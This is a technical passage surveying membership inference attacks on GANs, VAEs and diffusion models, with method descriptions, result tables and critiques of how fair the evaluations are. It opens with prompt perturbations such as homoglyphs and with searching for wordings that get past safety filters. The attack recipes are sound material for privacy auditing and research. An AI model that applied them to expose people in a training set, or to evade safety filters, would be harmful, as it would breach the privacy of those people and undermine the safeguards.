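Attackers can also alter the text input. Sun and colleagues list changes to single characters, added or removed words, arbitrary replacements and synonyms. They expect spelling and grammar checks to catch most of these changes, but not synonyms. That is too optimistic for text-to-image systems, because many legitimate prompts are lists of keywords with unusual names and no grammar to check.

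A change to a prompt can also be invisible to the reader. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Struppek, Hintersdorf et al., 2022) reports that replacing single Latin letters in prompts with similar-looking characters from other scripts shifted the images toward stereotypes of the cultures associated with those scripts. A model's owner can reduce this risk by converting lookalike characters to a standard form before encoding the prompt, but the conversion must not damage prompts in languages that use those characters.

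To measure the effect of changing a prompt, testers should generate one image from the original prompt and one from the changed prompt, using the same starting noise, and repeat this for many noise samples. They should then compare the differences within these pairs to the differences between images made from the original prompt with different noise. Otherwise, they may mistake random variation for an effect of the new wording.

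Testing a few hand-picked rewordings of a prompt is not enough, because a ten-word prompt has about 60 million versions if each word has five synonyms. Testers can sample these at random to estimate how the system behaves for ordinary users, but an attacker will search for the worst case. An attacker who has the text encoder can use its gradients to narrow the search. Attackers also look for wordings that get past a safety filter, so owners should test the filter and the model together.

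## Testing whether a record was in the training data of a GAN or VAE

Membership inference can succeed even if the model is working as intended. The attack relies on differences in how the model handles training records and new records.

### The membership game

A membership test is a game between a tester and an attacker:

1. The tester picks a record and a training set that does not contain it.
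2. The tester flips a coin. On heads, they add the record to the training set, and on tails, they leave it out.
3. They train the model, then give the attacker the record and the agreed level of access, such as generated samples only.
4. The attacker guesses how the coin landed.

An attacker who ignores the model guesses correctly half the time, so one who does better over many rounds must have learned something about the record from the model.

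This version of the game requires a new model for every round. The early studies of GANs and VAEs reduced the computation by training one model on part of a data set, then asking the attacker to separate the training records (members) from held-out records (non-members). This test is fair only if both groups come from the same source. If all the members were photographs from 2005 and all the non-members were from 2015, an attacker could tell them apart without the model.

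### Measuring success

The attacker usually computes a score for each record and labels the record a member if the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker mislabels as members. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes an attack's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and the AUC equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

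The table compares two hypothetical attacks with the same AUC. Attack A gives members slightly higher scores than non-members on average, and the scores of both groups follow bell-shaped distributions. Attack B identifies 10 percent of the members with certainty and guesses on all other records.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| True positive rate at 50% false positives | 57% | 55% |
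| True positive rate at 10% false positives | 13.5% | 19% |
| True positive rate at 1% false positives | 1.6% | 10.9% |

With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an attacker who accepts ten false positives finds 16 members with attack A and 109 with attack B. Attack B is worse for the people in the training set. The difference is visible in the true positive rate at a 1 percent false positive rate, but not in the AUC.

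The reliability of an accusation also depends on what share of the candidates are members. If only 1,000 of 100,000 candidates are members, attack B at the same threshold makes 109 correct accusations and 990 false ones.

### Reading the discriminator's confidence

A GAN's discriminator is trained on the same records many times. If it overfits, it assigns those records higher confidence of being real than it assigns other real records. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017), the first study of membership inference against generative models, bases an attack on this difference. The attacker ranks all candidate records by the discriminator's confidence and labels the top $n$ as members, where $n$ is the size of the training set.

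An attacker without access to the target model's discriminator can train a substitute by collecting samples from the target and using them as the "real" data for their own GAN. The new GAN's discriminator learns to recognize the target's outputs. If the target overfits, this discriminator also gives high scores to the training records that those outputs resemble. The attack works against any generative model, including a VAE.

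The table shows the share of the $n$ named records that were members. The target was a DCGAN, a GAN built from convolutional layers.

| Data | Training set | Guessing | Real discriminator | Substitute | Substitute, with some images known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces (LFW) | 1,323 of 13,233 | 10% | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 6,000 of 60,000 | 10% | 100% | 37% | 58% |
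| Retina scans | About 17,500 of 88,702 | 20% | 95% | 22% | 81% |

Hayes and colleagues call these shares accuracies, which is easy to misread because random guessing scores 10 or 20 percent instead of 50. On the faces, 40 percent means that 529 of the images the attacker named as members were members and 794 were not. The true positive rate is therefore 40 percent and the false positive rate is 6.7 percent, which is a substantial leak.

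In the last column, the attacker knew 30 percent of the training images and 30 percent of the remaining images, and used them to train the substitute. The description of the attack suggests that these images were also among the candidates the attacker ranked. If so, part of the improvement came from images whose membership the attacker already knew.

Other designs leaked less. BEGAN, whose discriminator is an autoencoder, leaked only 19 percent of its training set on CIFAR-10, but 62 percent on the faces. A DCGAN combined with a VAE leaked little on CIFAR-10 for about 250 passes through the data, but 80 percent by pass 400. Hayes and colleagues defend training for 400 passes on the grounds that the original developers of DCGAN and BEGAN trained for even longer, after adjusting for the size of the training set.

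The discriminator is not always the best source of information. In *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019) found that using the discriminator to identify members worked no better than guessing on MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, it was 97.6 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The objects in the GAN's CIFAR-10 samples were too blurry to recognize, so a discriminator can memorize its training data even when the generator produces nothing like it.

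### Comparing the record with generated samples

An attacker who has only generated samples can check whether any are suspiciously close to the record. Hilprecht and colleagues draw $n$ samples $g_1, \ldots, g_n$ and compute the share that fall within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the record $x$:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[d(g_i, x) \le \varepsilon]$$

They call this a Monte Carlo attack because it estimates a probability by random sampling. It must ignore distant samples. Hayes and colleagues had tried using the average distance to all samples and did no better than guessing. If three samples in a million are near-copies of a record, they hardly change the average, even though they are the attacker's best evidence.

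The test's accuracy also depends on how distance is measured. For most tests, Hilprecht and colleagues measured distances between images using their first 40 principal components, or 120 for CIFAR-10. Comparing color histograms instead gave results no better than guessing.

They set $\varepsilon$ to the median distance between a candidate and its nearest generated sample. Exactly half the candidates then have at least one sample within $\varepsilon$, and the attacker labels that half as members. With this setting, counting samples within $\varepsilon$ gives the same answer as ranking candidates by the distance to their nearest sample. *GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2019) uses that distance directly, so it doesn't need $\varepsilon$.

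Neither version worked well against single records, even though Hilprecht and colleagues trained on only a tenth of each data set to provoke overfitting and gave the attacker a million samples. Against VAEs, accuracy was 60 percent on MNIST, 54 percent on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and 52 percent on CIFAR-10. Because the attacker always labels half of an evenly split set as training records, 60 percent accuracy means a true positive rate of 60 percent and a false positive rate of 40 percent, which would be useless as evidence that any particular record was in the training data.

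Attacks improve slowly as the attacker draws more generated samples. Chen and colleagues trained PGGAN, a GAN that raises its image resolution in stages during training, on 20,000 faces from CelebA and then attacked it. Increasing the number of generated samples from 64 to 100,000 raised the AUC of their nearest-sample attack from 0.51 to 0.55. With 100,000 samples, a substitute discriminator reached 0.57 and the Monte Carlo attack reached 0.53.

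### Searching for the best reconstruction

An attacker who can choose latent codes does not have to wait for a lucky sample. They can search for the code whose output is closest to the record:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \lambda_1 \|x - G(z)\|^2 + \lambda_2 L_{\text{LPIPS}}(x, G(z)) + \lambda_3 \left(\|z\|^2 - \dim(z)\right)^2$$

The first term compares pixels, and LPIPS compares features that a neural network extracts from the two images. The last term keeps the code's length close to that of a random code. The attacker uses the distance that remains after the search as a score, and a small score suggests that the record was in the training data.

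Chen and colleagues gave the attacker without the weights at most 10 iterations of trial-and-error search, and the attacker with the weights up to 1,000 iterations of gradient-based search. The gap between the two attackers' results therefore partly reflects how long each one searched, and an attacker without the weights might do better than the published results by searching longer.

A search can also fail by getting stuck on a poor match, and a tester would then mistake a member for a non-member. To check for this, Chen and colleagues ran the search on images the generator had produced, for which a perfect code must exist, and it found a nearly exact match more than 99 percent of the time. Anyone who reports that a model resists this attack should run the same check.

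A VAE's encoder makes the search unnecessary. In the reconstruction attack by Hilprecht and colleagues, the attacker runs the record through the encoder, draws codes from the resulting distribution (a few hundred are enough), decodes them and averages their distances from the original record. The attack's accuracy on single records was 70 percent on MNIST, 57 percent on Fashion-MNIST and 98.5 percent on CIFAR-10.

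This attack needs the encoder to find the codes, so it partly fills one of the cells that Sun and colleagues marked "TBD". An owner who releases a VAE only for generation should leave the encoder out.

### Calibration against a reference model

Some records are easy for any generator to reproduce. A face against a plain wall will have a small distance whether or not it was in the training set, while a face with an elaborate hat may have a large distance even if it was. Chen and colleagues correct for this with a reference model, trained on similar data that does not include the candidates. They subtract the reference model's distance from the target's:

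$$L_{\text{cal}}(x) = L_{\text{target}}(x) - L_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

| Record | Distance on the target | Distance on the reference | Calibrated distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

Without calibration, the attacker would pick record A because the target model reproduces it more closely than record B. But the reference model, which was not trained on A, reproduces it just as well, so A is easy to reproduce. The target reproduces B much better than the reference does, as one would expect if B had been in the target's training set, so with calibration the attacker picks B.

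Chen and colleagues also derive an approximate membership probability, $1/(1 + e^{L_{\text{cal}}})$, which is about 0.50 for A and 0.55 for B. The derivation assumes that half the candidates are members and that one reference model represents every model trained without the record. The probability also changes with the units of distance, so the calibrated distance is safer to use for ranking records than for estimating the probability of membership.

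For attackers with access to the weights, calibration raised the AUC on CelebA from 0.59 to 0.68 for PGGAN and from 0.63 to 0.76 for VAEGAN, a VAE-GAN hybrid. For attackers with only generated faces, the gain was at most 0.01. The gain from generated samples alone was much larger for a GAN trained on the location histories of 2,048 Instagram users, where the AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.72.

Chen and colleagues write that calibration improves the attack in all cases. In their results, however, it made no difference against DCGAN when the attacker had the model's weights, and it lowered the AUC from 0.99 to 0.96 against a GAN trained on 64 patient records.

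The next table shows how much each level of access helps the attacker, for models trained on 20,000 faces. The first three rows give calibrated results. In the last row, the attacker reads the discriminator for the two GAN-based models and runs the reconstruction attack on the VAE.

| Attacker's access | PGGAN | VAEGAN | VAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated samples | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Choice of latent code | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
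| Weights of the generator or decoder | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Whole model | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

Two entries in the last row are lower than those above them, although an attacker with the whole model could run any of the attacks. A model's owner should therefore judge the risk at each level of access by the best attack it allows. For VAEGAN and the VAE, that is the calibrated search. VAEGAN had the worst image quality of the four GAN-type models tested on faces, so poor image quality does not protect a model once its weights are public.

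These results come from testing whether a person's photographs were in the training set, which is easier than testing whether one particular photograph was. The training set contained every selected photograph of the people chosen for it. When Chen and colleagues instead chose photographs at random, so that the same person could appear both inside and outside the training set, the AUC of the uncalibrated attack using PGGAN's weights fell from 0.59 to 0.54.

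### Testing a group of records together

People often contribute several records at once, such as all the pictures on a phone or all the scans of one patient. If an attacker knows that a group of records is either all in the training set or all out of it, they can combine weak evidence from each record. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2018) call this a co-membership attack in *Performing Co-Membership Attacks Against Deep Generative Models*.

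The simplest method is to average the scores. If single scores are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC for groups of $n$ records is

$$\text{AUC}_n = \Phi\left(\sqrt{n}\; \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_1)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Attack A, with an AUC of 0.55 on single records, would reach 0.84 on groups of 64.

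Hilprecht and colleagues studied a similar test for a regulator who suspects that a company trained a model on a data set without permission. The regulator has two sets of 100 records, exactly one of which comes from the training data. The regulator scores all 200 records, takes the 100 highest and chooses the set that contributed more of them. Against the MNIST VAE, the Monte Carlo attack was right about 60 percent of the time on single records but almost 100 percent on sets. Against a GAN, it picked the right set about 75 percent of the time. The hardest part for a real regulator may be finding a comparison set that resembles the suspected one in every respect except membership.

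Liu and colleagues share information within the group during the search itself. A small attacker network $A$ takes a record and outputs a latent code, and the attacker trains it on all $n$ records together to minimize

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x_i - G(A(x_i))\|$$

where $G$ is the published generator or decoder. Each adjustment that improves the code for one record also changes the codes for the others, so the network has to find a rule that suits the whole group. The average error that remains is the group's score. The attacker needs the weights in practice, but no examples known to be from the training set.

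| Data | Model | 1 record | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 60,000 images | GAN | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| | VAE | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| CelebA, 12,500 images | GAN | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.71 | n/a |
| | VAE | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.79 | n/a |
| Chest X-rays, 1,000 images | GAN | 0.85 | 0.96 | n/a | n/a |
| | VAE | 0.68 | 0.76 | n/a | n/a |

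The AUCs for large groups are rough estimates because they are computed from few groups. Liu and colleagues divided 512 training images into groups, which gives only eight groups of 64, and did the same with the non-members. The small number of groups may explain why the AUC for the MNIST VAE falls from 0.81 to 0.70 before rising again.

It is also unclear how much the shared network contributes. A direct search for each latent code can benefit from a group too, because an attacker can average the errors of the separate searches. Liu and colleagues argue that it cannot, because it shares nothing between records. Direct search had an AUC of 0.57 on single images from the MNIST GAN, and the formula above predicts that averaging would raise this to 0.92 for groups of 64, the same as the shared network achieved. The experiment shows that groups are much easier to identify than single records,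 but a fair test of sharing would have to include this simpler attack.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a model needs about 1,000$n$ training images to keep the AUC of attacks on groups of $n$ records below about 0.75. They based this rule on one GAN design trained on MNIST. It did not hold on the X-rays, where the GAN had 1,000 training images and the AUC for single records was 0.85.

### How success falls as the training set grows

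A small training set is easier to memorize. Chen and colleagues trained GANs on increasingly large sets of faces and of intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, a hospital database with 1,071 yes-or-no entries per patient. The AUCs in the table are uncalibrated.

| Training records | Faces, generated samples | Patients, generated samples | Patients, generator's weights | Patients, discriminator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
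| 64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2,048 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 8,192 | n/a | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.98 |

Attacks using generated samples were near-perfect only against models trained on a few hundred records. With 20,000 training faces, the AUC was 0.51. Access to the generator's weights still helped the attacker at somewhat larger training set sizes, but with 8,192 patients, the AUC was only 0.54 without calibration and 0.59 with it.

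Attacks on VAEs also become less accurate as the training set grows. When Hilprecht and colleagues increased the MNIST training set from 6,000 to 24,000 images, the Monte Carlo attack's accuracy fell from 60 to 51 percent on single records and from almost 100 to 58 percent on sets. The reconstruction attack's accuracy fell from 70 to 57 percent on single records but was still 98.5 percent on sets.

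The discriminator is the main exception, since it identified patients almost perfectly at every training-set size in the table. Hayes and colleagues also found that attacks on the real discriminator reached almost 100 percent at any training-set size. A hospital that tested only its generated records would miss this risk.

Hayes and colleagues also report that their substitute discriminator gained less over guessing as the training set grew, and gained almost nothing when that set made up 90 percent of the data. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when nine in ten candidates are members, guessing is already right 90 percent of the time and no attack could gain more than 10 percentage points.

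A generative model can produce more varied samples and still be more vulnerable to membership attacks. Liu and colleagues trained a new GAN on the images that an earlier GAN had reproduced least accurately. Its outputs were more diverse than those of a GAN trained on a random selection of the same size, but membership attacks against it succeeded more often.

An attack with a low AUC on a large training set can still seriously expose some records. An attack that recognized 400 of 20,000 training faces with certainty and guessed about the rest would have an AUC of 0.51, the same as the nearest-sample attack on PGGAN. The published averages don't show whether the risk is concentrated in a few faces or spread almost evenly, so an owner who repeats these tests should also report the true positive rate at a 1 percent false positive rate.

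## Membership tests on diffusion models and when to trust them

Most attacks that identify the training records of GANs and VAEs barely work on diffusion models. In *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?*, Duan, Kong and colleagues (2023) tried several on a model trained on half of the CIFAR-10 training images. The nearest-sample and Monte Carlo attacks were right about 51 percent of the time and a substitute discriminator 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Generated images were almost as close to the held-out images (an FID of 9.85) as to the training images (9.66), so comparing a record with samples reveals little about whether it was in the training set. The tests that work measure how well the network predicts noise.

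### Why training images have a lower error

Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, derive the best possible noise predictor for a finite training set. Given a noisy image $g$, it calculates the probability $r_i(g)$ that each training image $x_i$ was the source, averages the training images with those weights, and treats whatever is left as noise:

$$\hat\epsilon^*(g, t) = \frac{g - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t} \sum_i r_i(g)\, x_i}{\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}}$$

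Suppose an image is a single pixel, the training set contains only the values 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the tester adds noise to 1, a member, the predictor subtracts 1 from the result and recovers the noise almost exactly. If the tester adds noise to 0.6, a non-member, the predictor still subtracts 1, the nearest training value, so its estimate of $\epsilon$ is off by about 4, although $\epsilon$ itself is typically about 1.

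A network that matched this predictor exactly could generate only copies of its training images. Real networks only approximate it, so the gap between members and non-members is much smaller. As with GANs and VAEs, some images are also easy for any model.

The simplest test adds random noise to the candidate and measures the network's error. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that this test could identify every member at a false positive rate of 0.01 percent when the added noise was weak, but that it became less accurate as the training set grew. The test's weakness is that an unlucky draw of noise can give a member a high error.

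### The Proximal Initialization Attack

Kong, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Membership Inference Attack for the Diffusion Model by Proximal Initialization*, replace the random noise with noise that the network itself predicts. Their attack, PIA, needs two queries:

1. Give the network the clean candidate $x_0$ at noise level 0 and record its prediction, $\epsilon_0 = \epsilon_\theta(x_0, 0)$.
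2. Mix $\epsilon_0$ into the candidate at a higher level $t$, and ask the network for the noise again.

The score is the distance between the two predictions:

$$R_{t,p} = \left\| \epsilon_0 - \epsilon_\theta\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon_0,\; t\right) \right\|_p$$

The attacker calls the candidate a member if $R_{t,p}$ is below a threshold $\tau$. Kong and colleagues used $p = 4$, which gives large differences extra weight, and $t = 200$ out of 1,000 for small image models. The same candidate always gets the same score.

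Choosing the threshold is difficult in practice because the attacker doesn't know which images are members. Kong and colleagues split CIFAR-10 in half four different ways and trained a model on each split. They set $\tau$ on one model so that 1 percent of non-members fell below it, then applied it to the other three. It identified 16.8 percent of their members with a false positive rate of 1.1 percent, almost the same as on the first model. So a threshold can carry over to another model, but only if the attacker can train a similar model on similar data, which few outsiders could do for Stable Diffusion.

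A variant called PIAN rescales $\epsilon_0$ so that its average size matches that of real noise. At a 1 percent false positive rate, PIAN raised the true positive rate from 13.7 to 31.2 percent on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 18.1 to 4.8 percent on Stable Diffusion. The variant that works better on a small model may therefore not be the better one on a large model.

PIA also works on some speech models. On Grad-TTS, which generates pictures of sound frequencies that other software turns into audio, it identified 94 percent of members for one data set and 21 percent for another. On two models that output audio directly, the best AUCs were 0.52 and 0.54. Kong and colleagues recommend such models for privacy, but the evidence is thin because the tests were developed on images, and a better test for audio might still succeed.

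### The step-wise error attack

Duan and colleagues' attack, SecMI, avoids random noise differently, by running a deterministic sampler backward to turn the candidate into a noisy version of itself. Ten queries take the candidate to noise level 100. Two more move it one step further and one step back, and the score is the squared distance between the versions before and after these two steps. The steps should nearly cancel if the candidate is a member.

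SecMI identified 9.1 percent of CIFAR-10 members at a 1 percent false positive rate using a simple threshold. A second version, which used a neural network trained on the pixel-by-pixel errors, identified 38 percent. That network was trained with correct labels for a fifth of the members and a fifth of the non-members, which an owner auditing their own model would have but an outsider usually wouldn't.

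### Measuring the spread of nearby training images

All of these scores can miss one kind of non-member. If the training set is −1 and 1 and the candidate is 0, the predictor's weighted average is exactly 0, so the candidate looks perfectly reconstructed. Do and Alabi therefore measure the expected squared distance from the candidate to a training image drawn with the weights $r_i$, which has two parts:

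$$M = \left\| \mathbb{E}[Y] - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x \right\|^2 + \text{tr}\, \text{Cov}(Y)$$

Here $x$ is the candidate and $Y$ is the drawn training image, scaled by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. The left-hand term is the error of the average, which earlier tests measured in some form. The right-hand term is the spread of the training images around that average, and in this example it reveals the non-member.

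The attacker can't see the training images, but can estimate the spread by nudging the input in a random direction. If one training image clearly explains the input, the predictor's guess of the clean image stays the same, and the whole nudge shows up as extra noise. If several images fit about equally well, the guess moves with the nudge, and less of the nudge shows up as noise. DIME computes both estimates from the same queries and adds them with weights tuned on known members and non-members.

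The table shows results from Do and Alabi's comparison, as the percentage of members identified at a 1 percent false positive rate. The CIFAR-10 model was trained on 25,000 images and the CelebA model on 30,000. SimA scores a candidate image using only the size of the noise the model predicts, averaged here over ten noisy copies of the image.

| Test | Queries | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
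| Plain loss | 1 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| PIA | 2 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| SecMI with a threshold | about 12 | 10.5 | 8.6 | 0.9 |
| SimA | 10 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| DIME | 2 | 30.9 | 11.6 | 14.3 |
| DIME | 11 | 47.2 | 14.1 | 15.3 |
| DIME | 31 | 50.8 | 18.8 | 15.3 |

The PIA and SecMI figures for CIFAR-10 are close to those in the original papers, which makes the comparison more credible. Do and Alabi also tuned every test on one half of the data and reported results on the other. DIME's advantage is large on CIFAR-10 and modest on CelebA. The ImageNet column has a separate problem with where its non-members came from.

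### Using the caption

A text-to-image model learns pictures together with their captions. CLiD, which Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests for membership by measuring how much a picture's caption reduces the model's error. Suppose a member and a non-member both have an error of 0.10 without their captions. If adding the caption lowers the error to 0.07 for one and 0.09 for the other, the first is more likely to be the member. Like calibration against a reference model, subtracting one error from the other also partly corrects for some pictures being easy for any model.

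CLiD needs at least two queries per candidate, one with the caption and one without. According to *Noise as a Probe* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the attacker must also control the inputs to the denoising network, know which base model the developer started from, and train a shadow model on similar data.

Captions matter for other tests too. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on half of a set of images from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. At a 1 percent false positive rate, SecMI identified 14 percent of members with the true captions, 9.4 percent with captions written by the captioning program BLIP, and 6 percent with no captions. A photographer who finds their picture in a scraped data set may know the caption the developer used, but someone with only the picture has to guess it.

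### Choosing the starting noise

Lian and colleagues' attack does not require noise predictions from the target. It relies on a flaw in the noise schedule. At the last training step, Stable Diffusion's inputs still contain the original image with a weight of about 0.07, so the model learns to use this faint trace. The attacker:

1. runs the public base model's sampler backward for 100 steps, which turns the candidate into noise that contains traces of it;
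2. gives this noise and the candidate's caption to the fine-tuned target, which generates one image;
3. measures the distance between that image and the candidate, and calls the candidate a member if the distance is small.

Lian and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four small data sets, each with 416 to 2,500 members and about as many non-members from the same source. Their attack identified 14 to 22 percent of members at a 1 percent false positive rate. It averaged 18.4 percent, slightly above SecMI's 17.7 percent and well above PIA's 8 percent, although PIA had beaten SecMI on CIFAR-10.

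When the attack started from ordinary random noise, its true positive rate on COCO fell from 21.8 percent to 7 percent. With BLIP's captions, it was 5.6 percent. The attack also works less well if the attacker guesses the wrong base model. It identified 20.2 percent of members with noise from the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only 8.4 percent with noise from the very different SDXL-turbo.

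### State the access, not the label

PIA, SecMI and DIME all require that the attacker can submit a noisy image and a noise level and receive the predicted noise. An ordinary image service accepts a prompt and returns a finished picture. Kong and colleagues describe PIA as "not fully end-to-end black-box" and suggest that services may one day offer the access it needs for image editing. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers are unlikely to get such access from today's services.

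Papers label the access these attacks need inconsistently. *MGE* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists PIA as black-box and SecMI as white-box, although both need the same queries. *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (2025) calls the setting gray-box and describes it as the mainstream one. Do and Alabi also use "gray-box" and rule out access to the weights, but elsewhere in the paper they write that gray-box attackers generally have the weights, internal representations or both.

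The term "gray-box" is also too vague for an owner who wants to know whether an interface is safe. For example, seeing previews of a half-denoised image is not enough to run PIA, because the attacker has to insert the candidate image into the denoising process.

The amount of computation per query also varies between tests. A PIA query takes one pass through the network. A query in Lian and colleagues' attack takes a complete generation with 50 denoising steps, plus 100 backward steps on the attacker's own computer. That attack is the closest to what a customer could do, but the customer must be able to choose the starting noise. Common open-source software allows this, but a service that draws the noise itself blocks the attack.

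An assessor should state in full what the attacker can query and what the attacker already has, for example, "The attacker submits a noisy image, a noise level and a caption, receives the predicted noise, and has 100 images known to be in the training set." If the model's weights are public, anyone can make these queries, and the main uncertainty is whether the attacker has the captions and the known training images.

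### When members and non-members come from different sources

Nobody outside a company can easily retrain a large model on half of its training set, so researchers who tested Stable Diffusion took non-members from a different dataset. Duan and colleagues and Kong and colleagues both used 2,500 pictures from LAION-Aesthetic as members and 2,500 from COCO as non-members. LAION-Aesthetic contains web pictures that a program rated as attractive, many of them artworks, while COCO contains snapshots of everyday scenes.

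If artworks are easier for any diffusion model than snapshots, a membership test can separate the two groups even on a model that trained on neither. Duan and colleagues criticized an earlier study for drawing members and non-members from different distributions, which they said made its attacks much easier. They drew both from the same distribution when testing their small models, but not when testing Stable Diffusion.

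SecMI, the attack by Duan and colleagues, identified 18.5 percent of members on Stable Diffusion at a 1 percent false positive rate, but only 9.1 percent on a CIFAR-10 model. The higher rate on Stable Diffusion seems surprising, because that model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, while the CIFAR-10 model trained on 25,000 pictures many times over. Duan and colleagues also note that Stable Diffusion 1.4 completed less than one pass through LAION-Aesthetic, so it may never have seen some of the supposed members.

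The effect of captions is another warning sign. On fine-tuned models, where members and non-members came from the same set, removing the captions lowered SecMI's AUC from 0.88 to 0.72 on COCO and from 0.89 to 0.86 on a Pokémon picture set. On the original Stable Diffusion, in Kong and colleagues' test, removing them raised SecMI's AUC from 0.69 to 0.72. One would expect results like these if the score depended more on the kind of picture than on what the model had memorized, but they aren't proof.

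Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2023) built a fairer test for Stable Diffusion in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, using non-members that resemble the members more closely. They concluded that earlier set-ups were misleading and that identifying single training images in large diffusion models remains very hard. In *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, Liang and You (2024) found that existing tests were much less accurate on pretrained models with less biased data, and they warned against relying on these tests as evidence of unauthorized use.

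Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, compared membership attacks with blind baselines, which are classifiers that try to tell members from non-members without seeing the model. A blind baseline can succeed only by using differences between the two groups. On eight published test sets, most of them text, blind baselines beat the best membership attacks. One of the eight was the set that Dubiński and colleagues had built, which shows how hard it is to find matching non-members after a model has been trained.

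If a blind baseline performs well, we can't tell from that test set whether a membership test detects anything. A weak baseline is only mildly reassuring, because a better classifier might still find a difference between members and non-members.

### What the fairer experiments show

Some results avoid this criticism. For CIFAR-10 and CelebA, researchers split each data set at random and trained a model on one half, so members and non-members differ only by chance. Do and Alabi also trained a model on 1,000 CelebA images for 500 passes, with no person's photographs in both groups, and DIME identified 22.4 percent of members at a 1 percent false positive rate. These experiments show that diffusion models can leak membership.

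Tests on CIFAR-10 and CelebA models are less informative about how much a large model leaks. These models are small and trained repeatedly on a few tens of thousands of images, and Kong and colleagues found that PIA became less accurate as they used more of each data set. A tester who leaves out the usual random mirroring of training images will also exaggerate the risk, because Duan and colleagues' attack worked much better on a model trained without it.

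Fine-tuned models are a more realistic target for these tests. A developer who adapts Stable Diffusion to a few hundred private pictures trains on each of them many times, and it is easy to split the pictures fairly into training and held-out sets beforehand. Lian and colleagues' results are good evidence that such pictures are at risk, but they are not evidence about the base model's training pictures.

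DIME's ImageNet result is the strongest recent claim about a larger model, but it compares members from ImageNet's training set with non-members from ImageNetV2, which other researchers collected years later by imitating the original procedure. DIME's AUC was 0.93, higher than on CelebA, even though ImageNet has more than a million training images. Do and Alabi point out that this network is about 16 times as large as the others and may match their theory better. Differences between the two datasets could also explain the result. A blind baseline on the two sets would show how plausible that is.

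When Mei and colleagues used PIA's score to steer a model toward its training images, the model sometimes produced crude pictures that scored as members but clearly were not training data. An ordinary photograph is unlikely to cause this error, but someone who wanted to fabricate evidence could design a picture that does.

### Testing a whole collection

An artist or photo agency often wants to know whether a developer used their collection, rather than one particular picture. *CDI*, by Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2025), tests this for diffusion models. The owner provides published pictures that the developer may have used and comparable ones that the developer cannot have had. CDI computes several membership scores for each picture, combines them into one, and tests whether the published pictures score higher on average. Dubiński and colleagues report that 70 pictures can be enough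 for more than 99 percent confidence.

This is plausible. If each set has 70 pictures and the scores in both sets are normally distributed with equal variance, a simple comparison of mean scores has a 50 percent chance of reaching 99 percent confidence when the AUC on single pictures is about 0.61.

But combining pictures also amplifies any other difference between the sets. Photographers usually publish their best work, and if their unpublished pictures are darker or less sharp, a large enough collection will give a highly significant result even for a model that was not trained on any of the pictures. The owner should run the same comparison on a model that is known not to have been trained on the collection. If that result is also significant, the test is detecting how the photographer chose which pictures to publish.

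CDI builds on existing membership scores, so it needs the same access to the model as they do. It makes tests on open models more reliable but does not make them possible on closed image services.

### What an accusation is worth

Even a valid test can produce mostly false accusations if few of the candidates are members. If $\pi$ is the share of candidates who are members, the share of accusations that are correct is

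$$\frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - \pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take a test with 20 percent true positives and 1 percent false positives, about as good as the best results on fine-tuned models. The table compares it with a stricter test, the neural-network version of SecMI on CIFAR-10, which found 7.6 percent of members at 0.1 percent false positives.

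| Share of candidates who are members | 20% true, 1% false positives | 7.6% true, 0.1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
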